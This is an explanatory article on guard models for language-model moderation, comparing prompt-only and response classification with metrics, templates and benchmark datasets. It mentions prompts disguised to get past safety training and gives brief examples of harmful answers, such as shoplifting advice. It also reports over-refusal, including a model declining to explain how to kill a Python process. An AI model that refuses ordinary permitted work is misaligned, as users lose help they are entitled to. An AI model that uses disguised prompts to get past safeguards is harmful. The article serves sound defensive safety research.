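# Moderating model outputs compared with moderating prompts alone

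## Guard models and their two tasks

A guard model is a classifier that checks whether text going into or out of a language model is harmful. Most guard models are language models themselves, usually fairly small ones fine-tuned for this task. They run alongside the response model, which answers users, and a product uses their classifications to determine what to let through.

*Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis in partnership with NVIDIA, describes two places where a guard can sit. An input guard reads the user's prompt before the response model does. If it blocks the prompt, nobody pays to generate an answer. An output guard checks the answer before the user sees it, and can catch harm that wasn't visible in the prompt. For example, an image-generating agent can receive an innocent request and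 still produce an inappropriate picture. Some products run both guards, and others only one.

A guard model returns at least a binary label, such as "safe" or "unsafe". Many guards add a category. Meta's Llama Guard 3 follows "unsafe" with the relevant entries from a list of 14 hazards, as Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* explains. Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, has three levels. The middle level, "Controversial", is for text whose harmfulness depends on context, according to *Qwen3Guard*, a page of Mozilla.ai's software documentation. Anyone who needs a binary label from this model has to decide whether to count "Controversial" as safe or unsafe. *PGuard* (2026), which compares a new guard with existing ones, counts it as unsafe.

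Some guards also report whether the response refuses the request. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain in *WildGuard* why refusal needs its own label. Suppose a user asks how to kill a Python process, a routine computing task. A correct answer and a confused reply that declines to give instructions for violence are both harmless, so they get the same harm label, even though only the correct answer helps the user.

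### The two tasks in notation

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the tasks a compact form. Let X be the user's prompt, R the response that the response model generates from it, and Y the label. The guard model then estimates one of two probabilities:

- Prompt classification: p(Y | X)
- Response classification: p(Y | X, R)

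In prompt classification, a guard model classifies the prompt X alone, so the task is p(Y | X), where Y is a binary label, safe or unsafe. In response classification, it classifies the response R, normally with the prompt as context, so the task is p(Y | X, R). A few classifiers use only the response, which makes their task p(Y | R). If the label is unsafe, most guards then predict a harm category, conditional on the same text and that label.

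The labels for a prompt and its response can differ. In the example Meta's researchers used to introduce Llama Guard, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe because it falls under criminal planning. A harmful request can also receive a harmless reply.

For brevity, Liu and colleagues omit from their notation the instruction text that the guard receives with every item. A guard can receive both X and R and still classify only X, because the instruction determines which text it classifies.

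### One model, two instructions

In *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the guard's input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions of what is and isn't allowed, a statement of whether to classify the user's messages or the agent's, the conversation itself, and the required output format. A developer can switch tasks by changing the wording of the input while using the same model. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has a slot for the role, "User" or "Agent", which appears in both the task description and the instruction to give a verdict. For Llama Guard 2, Meta limited the verdict instruction to the last message from that role, which removes an ambiguity in longer conversations.

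WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, uses a template with separate fields for the prompt and the response, and no role slot. Every output has three lines: whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. When there is no response, Rao and colleagues put an empty string in that field and train the model to write "N/A" on the last two lines.

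When WildGuard is given a prompt and the full response to it, it processes both before generating its verdict on the prompt. That verdict is therefore not strictly p(Y | X), because it can also depend on the response. WildGuard generates its output from left to right, with the verdict on the prompt first, so its verdict on the response can depend on its verdict on the prompt.

Qwen3Guard's task depends on its input. It judges the prompt when given only a prompt, but when given a prompt and a response, it judges the response and labels whether it is a refusal. Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, goes furthest in letting the developer define the task in words. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), the developer writes the policy as a yes/no question, such as whether a text promotes physical violence or whether a response is a refusal, and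 supplies a prompt, a response or both as the document to judge.

The wording of the moderation instruction can change results a good deal, so differences between two guard models' scores may partly reflect differences in their policy texts. In *GuardBench*, Bassani and Sanchez (2024) took Mistral-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose model with no special training for moderation, and replaced its moderation prompt with the policy text of MD-Judge, a guard that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same Mistral 7B family. On a set of 178 hateful instructions, the share that the general model caught rose from 64% to 91%, above MD-Judge's 87%. It beat MD-Judge on many of the test sets, though not all.

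### From token scores to a decision

A guard of this kind generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns a raw score, called a logit, to every token in its vocabulary, and the guard's probability has to come from these logits. In Llama Guard's vocabulary, "safe" and "unsafe" are each a single token, so the first token of the output gives the whole verdict, and only the logits for that step are needed to calculate the probability.

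Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two label tokens, z(safe) and z(unsafe), and rescale them so that the two probabilities sum to one:

p(unsafe) = exp(z(unsafe)) / [exp(z(safe)) + exp(z(unsafe))]

If the logit for "unsafe" is 3 and the logit for "safe" is 1, the result is about 0.88. Only the gap between the two logits matters, so 13 and 11 would give the same result. Shieldstral calculates its score the same way from "yes" and "no". The formula ignores every other token, which is harmless as long as the guard puts nearly all its probability on the two labels. Fine-tuning makes that a fair assumption. When Inan and colleagues gave the moderation task to the Llama 2 model that Llama Guard is built on, without fine-tuning or examples, it produced only malformed outputs.

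A developer then sets a threshold and treats everything above it as unsafe. Picking the label with the higher probability is the same as setting the threshold at one half, and this is how *DARWIN* (2026) gets a decision from ShieldGemma, Google's guard, whose labels are "Yes" and "No". A lot of software doesn't use the probability. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *WildGuard* describes a wrapper that leaves the score blank and combines the three labels into a single verdict, which is a fail if either the request or the response is harmful. A good refusal of a harmful request therefore fails too. That may suit a product designed to avoid such conversations entirely, but the verdict no longer measures how harmful the response was.

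Under any rule, the decisions fall into four groups. The counts below are invented for an example in which a guard reads 200 harmful and 250 unharmful prompts.

| | Guard's verdict: harmful | Guard's verdict: unharmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful | 180 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Labelled unharmful | 30 (false positives) | 220 (true negatives) | 250 |

Precision is the share of the guard's "harmful" verdicts that are correct, here 180 of 210, or 86%. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags, 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of unharmful items that it wrongly flags, 30 of 250, or 12%. Artificial Analysis instead reports specificity, the share of safe content that the guard lets through, which is 100% minus the false-positive rate (here 88%). Raising the threshold never adds flagged items, so recall and the false-positive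 rate each fall or stay the same. The same definitions apply to response classification, with responses in place of prompts.

The totals in the table match those of XSTest, a real set of 450 prompts whose safe prompts contain words that often appear in unsafe requests. On XSTest, Mozilla.ai measured a false-positive rate of 1.2% for WildGuard and 12.8% for Qwen3Guard. The gap probably overstates the difference between the models, because Rao and colleagues modelled part of WildGuard's training data on XSTest's categories, and Mozilla.ai's wrapper by default blocks whatever Qwen3Guard labels "Controversial".

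### From social media filters to guard models

Automatic moderation is older than chatbots. Google released Perspective API, a tool for flagging toxic comments, in 2017. By 2021, Jigsaw, the Google unit behind it, was processing about 500 million requests a day, according to OODA Loop. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day. Open models such as Detoxify were trained on Jigsaw's collections of labelled comments.

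These classifiers were a poor fit for filtering language models, though they were the obvious choice. Bassani and Sanchez point out that people write differently to a chatbot than on a forum, and that model-written text differs from both in style and length. They add that the older training sets mostly cover hate and discrimination, and leave out requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks. In their tests on AdvBench Behaviors, a set of 520 harmful instructions, the original Detoxify model caught 2% and Llama Guard caught 84%. The gap was far smaller on HateCheck, a set of hateful and non-hateful statements much closer to what Detoxify was built for. There, Detoxify had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.76 and Llama Guard had 0.94.

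Llama Guard has about 60 times as many parameters as Detoxify, which may explain some of the difference. Size can't explain all of it, because ToxiGen HateBERT, which is as small as Detoxify but was trained on machine-written hate speech, caught 55% of the same 520 instructions.

When Inan and colleagues released Llama Guard in December 2023, they also complained that no available tool distinguished between risk from the user and risk from the AI agent, although users mostly ask for information and agents mostly provide it. They believed theirs was the first work to treat prompt and response moderation as separate tasks. To teach one model both tasks, they took prompts from an Anthropic dataset, generated a mix of cooperative and refusing responses with an internal Llama model, and had Meta's red team (staff who probe models for failures) label the prompt and the response in each of the 13,997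 pairs. The team marked 6,769 prompts and 7,447 responses as unsafe. At least 678 of the unsafe responses therefore followed a safe prompt, and a model that copied the prompt's label onto the response would have mislabeled them.

Several other guards from around that time judged only prompts or only responses. MD-Judge and BeaverDam, for example, were trained to judge responses. WildGuard, from June 2024, classifies prompt harm, response harm and refusal in a single pass. It was trained on 48,783 standalone prompts and 37,976 prompt–response pairs. The refusal label proved useful, as WildGuard detected refusals with an F1 of 88.6 out of 100 on its team's own test set, compared with 53.8 for Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 2 has no refusal label, so Rao and colleagues counted its "safe" verdicts as refusals, which is about the best anyone can do with such a guard.

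Training on all three tasks together seems to have helped the model judge responses. Averaged over four public test sets, the joint model scored 82.4 on response harm, while a model that Rao and colleagues trained on that task alone scored 76.4. Joint training made little difference for prompts.

### Guard models in use in late 2026

Nobody publishes a census of deployed guard models, so the best guide to which ones matter is which ones researchers use as baselines. *UniGuard* (October 2026) calls Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 widely used. *PGuard*, from November, compares itself with WildGuard, PolyGuard, YuFeng-XGuard, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, and two versions of Qwen3Guard: a generative one and a streaming one, which scores a response while it is still being written. *DARWIN* adds ShieldGemma, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard. WildGuard dates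 from June 2024, and its continued use in these comparisons suggests that it has held up well, or at least that it is a convenient baseline.

The two older templates are still in use. In the prompts that Artificial Analysis reproduces, NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard has an instruction close to Llama Guard's, and its Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning model opens with WildGuard's wording almost verbatim. *TRACE* (2026) describes PolyGuard as returning WildGuard's three labels plus the risk categories.

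Newer designs depart from the pattern in opposite directions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and reasons about it before answering. In *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, OpenAI recommends it where explainable labels matter more than speed. Stepanov and Smechov (2026) present Opir, a family of guards that classify the input directly, without generating text. Its smallest versions have fewer than 100 million parameters.

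Nearly all the guards on these lists can judge both prompts and responses, but published comparisons often test them only on prompts. Artificial Analysis ran its models on 7,232 prompts and left the response slot empty wherever a template had one, and *DARWIN* evaluates every baseline as a prompt classifier. A high rank in either comparison is evidence of how well a model estimates p(Y | X), but doesn't show how well it estimates p(Y | X, R).

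## What makes a response harmful

"Harmful" means different things in prompt labels and response labels. A harmful prompt asks for something that an assistant shouldn't provide, and a harmful response provides it. A refusal is a response that declines the request, whether or not the request was harmful. A harmful prompt usually gets a harmful response unless the model refuses, and a refusal is usually harmless. People often assume that both are always true, but a guard model that relies on them will make predictable mistakes.

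Rao and colleagues instructed the annotators of WildGuard's test set to give each exchange the same three separate labels that the guard outputs. The list of harms is the same for prompts and responses: hateful or explicit language, malicious uses such as fraud, misinformation, privacy violations, and anything else that is harmful by common sense. A prompt is harmful if it requests such content, even implicitly, and a response is harmful if it includes it. Annotators had to judge the prompt and the response independently of each other.

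### The four combinations

| Prompt | Response | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unharmful | Unharmful | A user asks how to strike a match without getting burnt, and the assistant explains. |
| Harmful | Harmful | A user asks how to shoplift without getting caught, and the assistant suggests distracting the staff. |
| Harmful | Unharmful | A user asks the same shoplifting question, and the assistant replies that theft is illegal. |
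| Unharmful | Harmful | A user asks what to do about a broken leg, and the assistant says to skip the hospital and follow a video. |

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked two versions of one model the shoplifting question. Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, recommended planning an escape route, while the version they had trained for safety warned of serious consequences. Because the prompt was identical, no prompt classifier could tell the two exchanges apart. The broken-leg advice resembles one of the examples of unsafe medical advice in *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025).

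Whether the model refuses does not determine an exchange's row in this table. For instance, the mistaken refusal to explain how to kill a Python process belongs in the same row as the exchange about matches.

### Hard cases

Some responses decline and then answer anyway. Rao and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says it can't help and then starts explaining how to make a bomb. They don't count this as a refusal, and the same goes for an answer that comes with warnings or is hidden in a story. In one of their worked examples, a user asks for abusive emails, supposedly for hate speech research, and the assistant writes them as messages to an alien stranded on Earth. The prompt should be labeled harmful, and the response should be labeled harmful and not a refusal. *CourtGuard* (2026), which presents a method for applying different safety policies, also notes that a disclaimer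 followed by instructions is unsafe under most operational standards.

Partial refusals are harder to judge because a response can be both a refusal and harmful. Rao and colleagues count a response as a refusal if the assistant does some of what the user asks and declines the rest, but their definition doesn't require the answered parts to be harmless.

Some guards are designed so that they can't label a response as both a refusal and harmful. The small guard in *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) predicts refusal and harm separately, but a predicted refusal changes the harm verdict to safe. The guard was trained on WildGuard's data, so it presumably learned to treat partial refusals as refusals. The paper reports results with and without some of the guard's other override rules, but not this one, so its effect is unknown. Rao and colleagues took a similar shortcut when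 they used GPT-4 as a judge, having it assess harm only if the response wasn't a refusal.

Translation raises a different problem. Suppose a user has received a threatening letter in a foreign language and asks for an English version. A faithful translation will also be threatening. Rao and colleagues' instructions don't mention translation, but taken literally they require annotators to label this response harmful, because annotators must disregard the request that explains it. Yet the user already had the letter, and may need the translation for the police. Another user might want the same threat translated in order to send it. The response would be identical, so labeling the two cases differently requires considering the prompt.

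The sample policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for its guardrail comparison has some of the terms needed to define a harmful response. It distinguishes a "request" for help with harm from a "depiction", where the user's message itself contains harmful content, and it exempts benign mentions for purposes such as news or prevention. However, the policy applies only to users' messages, and it is unclear how it would classify a pasted threat.

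A one-word answer can be harmful even though the word itself contains nothing harmful. "Yes" is good advice if the user asked whether to see a doctor about a broken leg, but bad advice if they asked whether it was fine to leave the leg alone. A classifier that sees only the output, such as LibrAI-LongFormer-harm, one of the baselines in WildGuard's evaluation, can't distinguish these cases. WildGuard's annotators could see the question. The sensible reading of their instructions is that they should use it to work out what the response means, without counting the question's own harmfulness against the response. This is easy to write into a guideline, but guard models may not manage to do it.

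A response that helpfully redirects the user is usually easy to label for harm. In another of WildGuard's worked examples, a user asks how to hide from their parents that they are starving themselves, and the assistant urges them to see a medical professional. The response counts as a refusal because it steers away from the request, and it is not harmful even though the prompt is.

The refusal label can be hard to apply. When Ji and colleagues asked the unmodified Alpaca-7B how to "get rid of" homeless people, it treated this as a question about ending homelessness and recommended affordable housing. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether that is a refusal that redirects or a full answer to a charitable reading of the question, but the response is harmless either way.

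Such responses are probably becoming more common, because developers now train models to give them. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training that rewards a model for helping as far as safety allows, either by redirecting the user or by giving a partial answer without actionable detail. Compared with training on refusals, this made models much more helpful, and safer on dual-use prompts (requests that could serve good or bad ends). *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. As bare refusals become less common, a refusal label becomes a less reliable indicator of whether a response was harmful.

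### Judging the pair as a whole

Ji and colleagues label the question and answer together. A pair is safe only if it is "risk-neutral" in all 14 of their harm categories, which range from hate speech to animal abuse. A risk-neutral pair doesn't cause or promote the harm in question. A harmful question can therefore be part of a safe pair if the answer removes the risk. They judge helpfulness separately, so accurate step-by-step instructions for making methamphetamine would be helpful in their sense and also extremely harmful.

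Ji and colleagues contrast judging the question and answer as a pair with the traditional method of scoring each utterance for toxicity, which rejects an exchange if the question alone scores high. That method turns away many users. Ji and colleagues point out that people who ask harmful questions aren't necessarily malicious, and that a good assistant would guide them towards something better. A system that judges the pair can also discard a bad answer and generate another without rejecting the question.

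If a user asks how to shoplift and the model gives a law-abiding answer, a toxicity filter might flag the exchange because of the question, although nobody has learned how to steal. Scoring utterances separately can also miss harmful exchanges. "Is it fine to leave my broken leg alone?" isn't toxic, and neither is "Yes", so both score low and the dangerous pair passes the filter.

Most of the questions in BeaverTails came from red-team prompts written to provoke harmful answers, but annotators labelled 43% of the 30,207 question-answer pairs in its smaller release as safe. Treating every question as proof of a harmful exchange would have misclassified those pairs.

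Risk-neutrality isn't quite the same as an unharmful response, though. Suppose a user writes a hateful rant and the assistant replies "I see." By Rao and colleagues' rule, the response is unharmful because it includes no hate. By Ji and colleagues' rule, one could argue that the pair is unsafe because the response does nothing to counter the hate speech in the prompt. Both Rao and colleagues and Zaratiana and colleagues still use BeaverTails to test response harm. The two definitions probably agree on most items, but *CourtGuard* gives a reason for caution. It attributes most of the changed labels in its BeaverTails subset to two mismatches: BeaverTails judges pairs, while many other datasets count the prompt's intent, and its harm categories differ from theirs. A smaller share came from responses that clearly enabled harm.

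For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues derived separate prompt and response labels from one label for the whole conversation. If annotators voted the conversation safe, both the prompt and the response are labeled safe. If they voted it unsafe, the prompt is labeled unsafe, and a panel of three language models classifies the response as safe or unsafe, since it may be a refusal. The prompt is labeled unsafe even if it looked innocent, on the grounds that it drew a harmful response.

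Under this rule, an unharmful prompt can never be paired with a harmful response, so only three of the four combinations of prompt and response labels can occur. A prompt's label can also depend on how the response model, in this case Mistral-7B-v0.1, answered it.

| Exchange | BeaverTails (pair) | WildGuard (prompt, response) | Aegis 2.0 (prompt, response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | Safe | Harmful, unharmful | Unsafe, safe |
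| Harmful request, harmful answer | Unsafe | Harmful, harmful | Unsafe, unsafe |
| Innocent question, harmful answer | Unsafe | Unharmful, harmful | Unsafe, unsafe |

Splitting the label mattered a great deal for training. When Ghosh and colleagues skipped the panel and gave each response its conversation's label, the guard's F1 on WildGuard's response test fell from above 0.75 to 0.51, which they describe as random-chance performance. Its F1 on the same test's prompts fell only a few points, to 0.79.

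A single dataset can also set different thresholds for prompts and responses. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025) built *SEA-SafeguardBench*, a test set for Southeast Asian languages, and found topics on which annotators couldn't agree, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family. They labelled these items "sensitive". Existing guards only classify text as safe or harmful, so the team counted sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. They reasoned that the response model can still answer a sensitive prompt with the caution it calls for, whereas a sensitive response may already contain something risky.

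### The argument for judging the exchange

The same reasoning supports a more general claim, that a completed exchange is better evidence than a prompt:

1. The purpose of moderating a language model is to stop it from delivering harm.
2. In a conversation, the response delivers the harm. The prompt goes only to the model.
3. The same prompt can get a harmful or a harmless response, depending on the model and on chance. A prompt therefore only predicts harm.
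4. A completed exchange includes the prompt, so anyone who reads it knows everything that a reader of the prompt knows, and also knows what the model answered.
5. The completed exchange is therefore better evidence of whether the model delivered harm.

The two answers to the shoplifting question make it hard to dispute that a prompt only predicts harm. More information gives an ideal judge better evidence, but a real guard model could do worse with more text if some of it is distracting. Most of the disagreement is about the purpose of moderation.

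One reply is that a prompt shows intent. Ghosh and colleagues put confessions in the same category as criminal planning, because people may tell a model about their crimes, and noticing this might help prevent something worse. The confession matters even if the response is safe. A user who tries ten wordings of a harmful request and gets ten refusals has received nothing harmful, but an operator may well want to know about the attempts. This is a good reason to classify prompts, but it concerns the user's intent, and the argument was about what the model delivered. A guard that reads the whole exchange and labels the prompt separately can assess both.

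Another reply is that blocking a prompt early saves money, which Ghosh and colleagues stress for image generators. Checking outputs can also slow a product down because the system may have to hold back the text until the guard has checked it, as Artificial Analysis notes. Neither point contradicts the argument, since a cheap early prediction can be worth having even if a later check is more accurate, and many products could use both.

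Some policies forbid the request itself. Under Artificial Analysis's sample policy, a message that asks for help with a crime is a violation, whatever the assistant answers. A school might reasonably have the same rule for its students. For an operator with such a policy, the harmfulness of the prompt is what matters, not a proxy for something else. Operators who mainly care about what their model tells people don't have this reason to prefer prompt labels.

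### A perfect prompt classifier, scored on responses

A guard can be perfect at one task and poor at the other. In an invented set of 1,000 exchanges, 100 have harmful prompts. The response model refuses 90 of these requests and complies with the other 10, giving a harmful answer each time. It also gives harmful responses to 2 of the 900 unharmful prompts, for a total of 12 harmful responses.

A perfect prompt classifier flags exactly the 100 harmful prompts, so its F1 on prompt harm is 1. Scored on response harm, the same 100 flags look very different:

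- Precision is 10/100, or 0.10, because 90 of the flags fall on refusals.
- Recall is 10/12, or about 0.83, because 2 harmful responses followed unharmful prompts.
- F1 is 2 × 0.10 × 0.83 / (0.10 + 0.83), or about 0.18.

Improving the classifier can't help, since it makes no mistakes about prompts. What changes the score is the response model. If it refuses a share r of the 100 harmful requests, there are 100(1 − r) correct flags out of 100, and 100(1 − r) + 2 harmful responses to find. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful responses:

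F1 = 200(1 − r) / (202 − 100r)

| Harmful requests refused | Harmful responses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 102 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 52 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| 80% | 22 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.33 |
| 90% | 12 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
| 99% | 3 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 100% | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Real models span much of this range. In 2024, Rao and colleagues gave several models 2,000 harmful prompts disguised to get past safety training. Tulu 2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, complied with 79.8% of them, and Llama 3 8B Instruct with 17.4%. A version of Tulu 2 with extra safety training on similar prompts complied with 2.3%. At those compliance rates, the perfect prompt classifier in the example would have F1 scores of 0.88, 0.29 and 0.04, respectively.

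A response guard that ignored the response and repeated its verdict on the prompt would get the same scores as a guard that moderated prompts alone. It would score very well on a test set made with a compliant response model and very poorly on one made with a cautious model.

F1 arguably penalizes the prompt classifier too much in one respect. If a product blocked all 100 harmful prompts, 90 of the users would have received a refusal anyway, so they lose little by being blocked. They lose more if the model would have redirected them to something useful.

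Some answers to harmful requests are harmless, though the example also assumes otherwise. Rao and colleagues' instructions mention an assistant that is asked how to make a bomb and explains how to make a bath bomb. That response is neither a refusal nor harmful, and each one like it would further lower the prompt classifier's precision.

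## How the prompt and response datasets are built

A prompt dataset needs only prompts and labels, but a response dataset also needs both harmful and unharmful responses, and a well-behaved chatbot won't write the harmful ones. Builders can obtain them in several ways, and the method they choose affects both the refusal rate in a test set and what the set can measure.

### Prompt sets

| Set | Source of the texts | Texts | Harmful |
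|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Web pages and model-written text | 1,680 | 31% |
| ToxicChat (hand-labelled test messages) | Users' first messages to a chatbot | 2,853 | 13% |
| XSTest | Written by hand | 450 | 44% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | Written by hand | 100 | 100% |
| HarmBench prompts | Written by hand | 239 | 100% |

Rao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Bassani and Sanchez all test prompt classification on the OpenAI Moderation set, although its texts didn't come from chatbot users. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, took them from CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, and from language models. The labels cover eight categories: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and severe forms of the first three. Bassani and Sanchez count a text as unsafe if it falls into any of them.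 A hateful paragraph from a website therefore counts as a harmful prompt even though it contains no request. A polite request for help with tax fraud would count as harmless because no category covers fraud.

Nearly a third of the set is harmful, far more than in real traffic. Among the user prompts that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% involved self-harm and 0.017% involved hateful threats. A random sample would have to be huge to contain enough of them, so builders usually search for harmful texts or write their own. For their training data, Markov and colleagues gave annotators a mix of random texts, texts that an earlier classifier had flagged, and texts for which its prediction was uncertain. In rare categories, this mix contained as many as 22 times more violations.

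*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is closer to real traffic. It draws on a random sample of the first messages that people sent to the online demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, during two weeks in spring 2023. The final dataset has 10,166 messages, 7.1% of them toxic.

The researchers labelled the messages themselves, with some help from software. Four of them first labelled the same 720 messages as a trial. In the main round, they ran 7,599 messages through Perspective API and labelled the 4,668 with very low scores as non-toxic without reading them. In the trial, this rule would have missed one of the 48 toxic messages. Two annotators read each remaining message and discussed any disagreements, and the team then used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages that both had overlooked. They later labelled another 2,756 messages by hand to enlarge the test set.

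Because of this shortcut, researchers use two versions of the ToxicChat test set. Bassani and Sanchez test guards on all 5,083 messages, of which 7% are harmful. Rao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues use only the 2,853 that people read, of which 12.7% are harmful. Llama Guard has an F1 of 0.56 on the full set and 0.62 on the smaller one. The extra messages can add false positives but no true positives, so they may explain the gap, though the two set-ups could also differ in other ways.

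Lin and colleagues also tried using Vicuna's replies to predict the toxicity labels. A small classifier trained on the user's message had an F1 of 72.1 out of 100, one trained on the reply had 63.3, and one trained on both had 72.6. They concluded that including the reply might not help. However, their labels describe the user's message, so the reply could only provide indirect evidence for them. The experiment did not test whether Vicuna's replies were harmful, or how easily a guard could have spotted the harmful ones.

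XSTest has a narrower purpose. Its 250 safe prompts cover ten kinds of false alarm, including homonyms, figures of speech and questions about the privacy of fictional characters. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write training prompts of the same kinds, including a request for Captain Ahab's social security number. Every safe prompt in XSTest was included because it might fool a classifier, so a guard's false-positive rate on XSTest is probably much higher than on ordinary messages.

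### Sets that contain only harmful prompts

Bassani and Sanchez gathered 28 existing English prompt sets for GuardBench, and 19 of them contain only harmful prompts. Such sets are easy to make because prompts written to be harmful don't need to be labeled afterwards. Many of them were originally made to test whether chatbots would comply.

Datasets that contain only harmful prompts can't be used to measure how often a guard wrongly flags unharmful ones. The false-positive rate can't be calculated because there are no unharmful prompts to divide by, and precision is 100% for any guard that flags at least one prompt. Only recall can still be measured, and a program that flags every message gets a perfect score.

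Reporting F1 on such a set adds no information. If precision is 1 and recall is R, then:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

On SimpleSafetyTests, Bassani and Sanchez report a recall of 0.92 for Llama Guard 2, while Rao and colleagues report an F1 of 0.958. These are the same result, because the set contains only unsafe prompts. Precision is therefore 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.92 / 1.92, or 0.958. Two of the five public prompt sets that Rao and colleagues average contain only unsafe prompts, so a guard that flags too much can get a higher average than it should.

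A guard that catches every harmful prompt in a test set can still block harmless ones. The defensive version of Aegis-Guard, an earlier NVIDIA guard, caught all 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests. Rao and colleagues also ran it as a filter on Tulu 2, the compliant model from the refusal-rate example, and gave the combined system 250 harmless prompts written in the style of attacks. The combined system turned away 16% of them, compared with 0.4% when WildGuard was the filter.

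All eight of GuardBench's conversation sets contain both harmful and harmless items, but not all of them test response classification. The guard classifies the last message in the conversation, which in some sets comes from the user.

### Where the answers come from

A cautious model refuses most harmful prompts, while a model with no safety training complies with most of them. A dataset built from only one of these models therefore has too few compliant responses or too few refusals.

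Ghosh and colleagues used Mistral-7B-v0.1 to answer the prompts in Aegis 2.0, but it complied with many of the harmful ones, which left too few refusals. They added more refusals using Gemma-2-27B, which they instructed to avoid engaging with harmful requests.

Rao and colleagues had trouble getting models to comply. For one group of prompts, which mix several harmless tasks with a harmful one, GPT-4 wrote good refusals but was too cautious to write the harmful answers, so the researchers got those from other models. Models also often refused harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

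Their main solution was to add a sentence to each prompt telling the model either to comply or to refuse. They sent these prompts to eight models, including three versions of Dolphin, a family of models that will answer almost anything. This gave them 35,642 training pairs, with one refusal and one compliant answer for each of 17,821 prompts.

| Set | Source of the prompts | Response model | Labels | Pairs | Harmful responses |
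|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails (test sample) | Red-team prompts | Alpaca-7B | People, judging the pair | 3,021 | 57% |
| SafeRLHF (test sample) | Same as BeaverTails | Three Alpaca models | People, comparing two answers | 2,000 | 50% |
| HarmBench responses | Harmful requests, mostly disguised | Various | People | 602 | 45% |
| WildGuardMix (test set) | Language models | Eight models, told to comply or refuse | Three people per pair | 1,725 | 17% |
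| XSTest-Response | XSTest | The same eight models | People | 446 | 17% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Four public collections | Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Gemma-2-27B | People for the dialogue, three language models for the response | 17,368 | See below |
| UnsafeQA | Harmful prompts from 20 sets | One uncensored model | By construction | 22,180 | 50% |

Most papers don't run the full BeaverTails and SafeRLHF sets, so the figures for both are for the samples that Rao and colleagues drew. Rao and colleagues describe the BeaverTails test split as 33,400 items, while Bassani and Sanchez count 11,088 after taking a majority vote among each pair's annotations. This suggests that most pairs appear about three times, once for each annotator. If so, a random sample can contain the same exchange twice with opposite labels, so no guard could get both right.

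SafeRLHF offers a cleaner test of whether a guard uses the response. It has two responses to each prompt, and Rao and colleagues kept only prompts with one safe and one unsafe response. A guard that ignored the responses would have to flag both or neither, so half its flags would be wrong and its F1 couldn't exceed 0.67, the score for flagging everything. WildGuard scored 0.64 and GPT-4 scored 0.68. The best result, 0.72, came from BeaverDam, which was trained on BeaverTails labels. The low scores may therefore partly reflect differences in what counts as harmful, although even BeaverDam did only slightly better than flagging everything.

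Papers that use the HarmBench responses differ in which prompt they show the guard. Most of these responses came from attacks, in which an automatic method rewrites a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. Rao and colleagues show the guard the rewritten prompt. Liu and colleagues show it the original request in their main test and the rewritten prompt in a separate test. The response is the same in both cases, but it may be easier for a guard to judge next to a plain request than next to a long, misleading prompt. Two scores on "HarmBench responses" are comparable only if the papers showed the guard the same kind of prompt.

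All the HarmBench prompts are harmful, so the set can't show whether a guard wrongly flags ordinary answers to innocent questions. The WildGuardMix test set can show this because it includes innocent prompts, many of which resemble harmful ones. About 44% of its prompts are harmful but only 17% of its responses are, partly because the models followed instructions to refuse many of the harmful requests.

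XSTest-Response has a similar share of harmful responses, with 78 harmful and 368 benign according to the table of test sets in Rao and colleagues' paper. The paper's text reverses these numbers, but the table is almost certainly right. When Rao and colleagues labelled this set for refusals, they counted 178 refusals and 271 compliant answers, so there are too few compliant answers for 368 responses to be harmful.

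The prompts in Aegis 2.0 come from Anthropic's published data on helpfulness and harmlessness and from three collections of attacks and unsafe questions. Twelve annotators labelled whole dialogues or standalone prompts, with at least three annotators for each item. They labelled 15,012 of the 29,048 items unsafe, 10,196 safe, and 3,840 "Needs Caution", a label for ambiguous cases. Ghosh and colleagues count these cases as safe, so 52% of the total is unsafe. Counting them as unsafe would raise the share to 65%.

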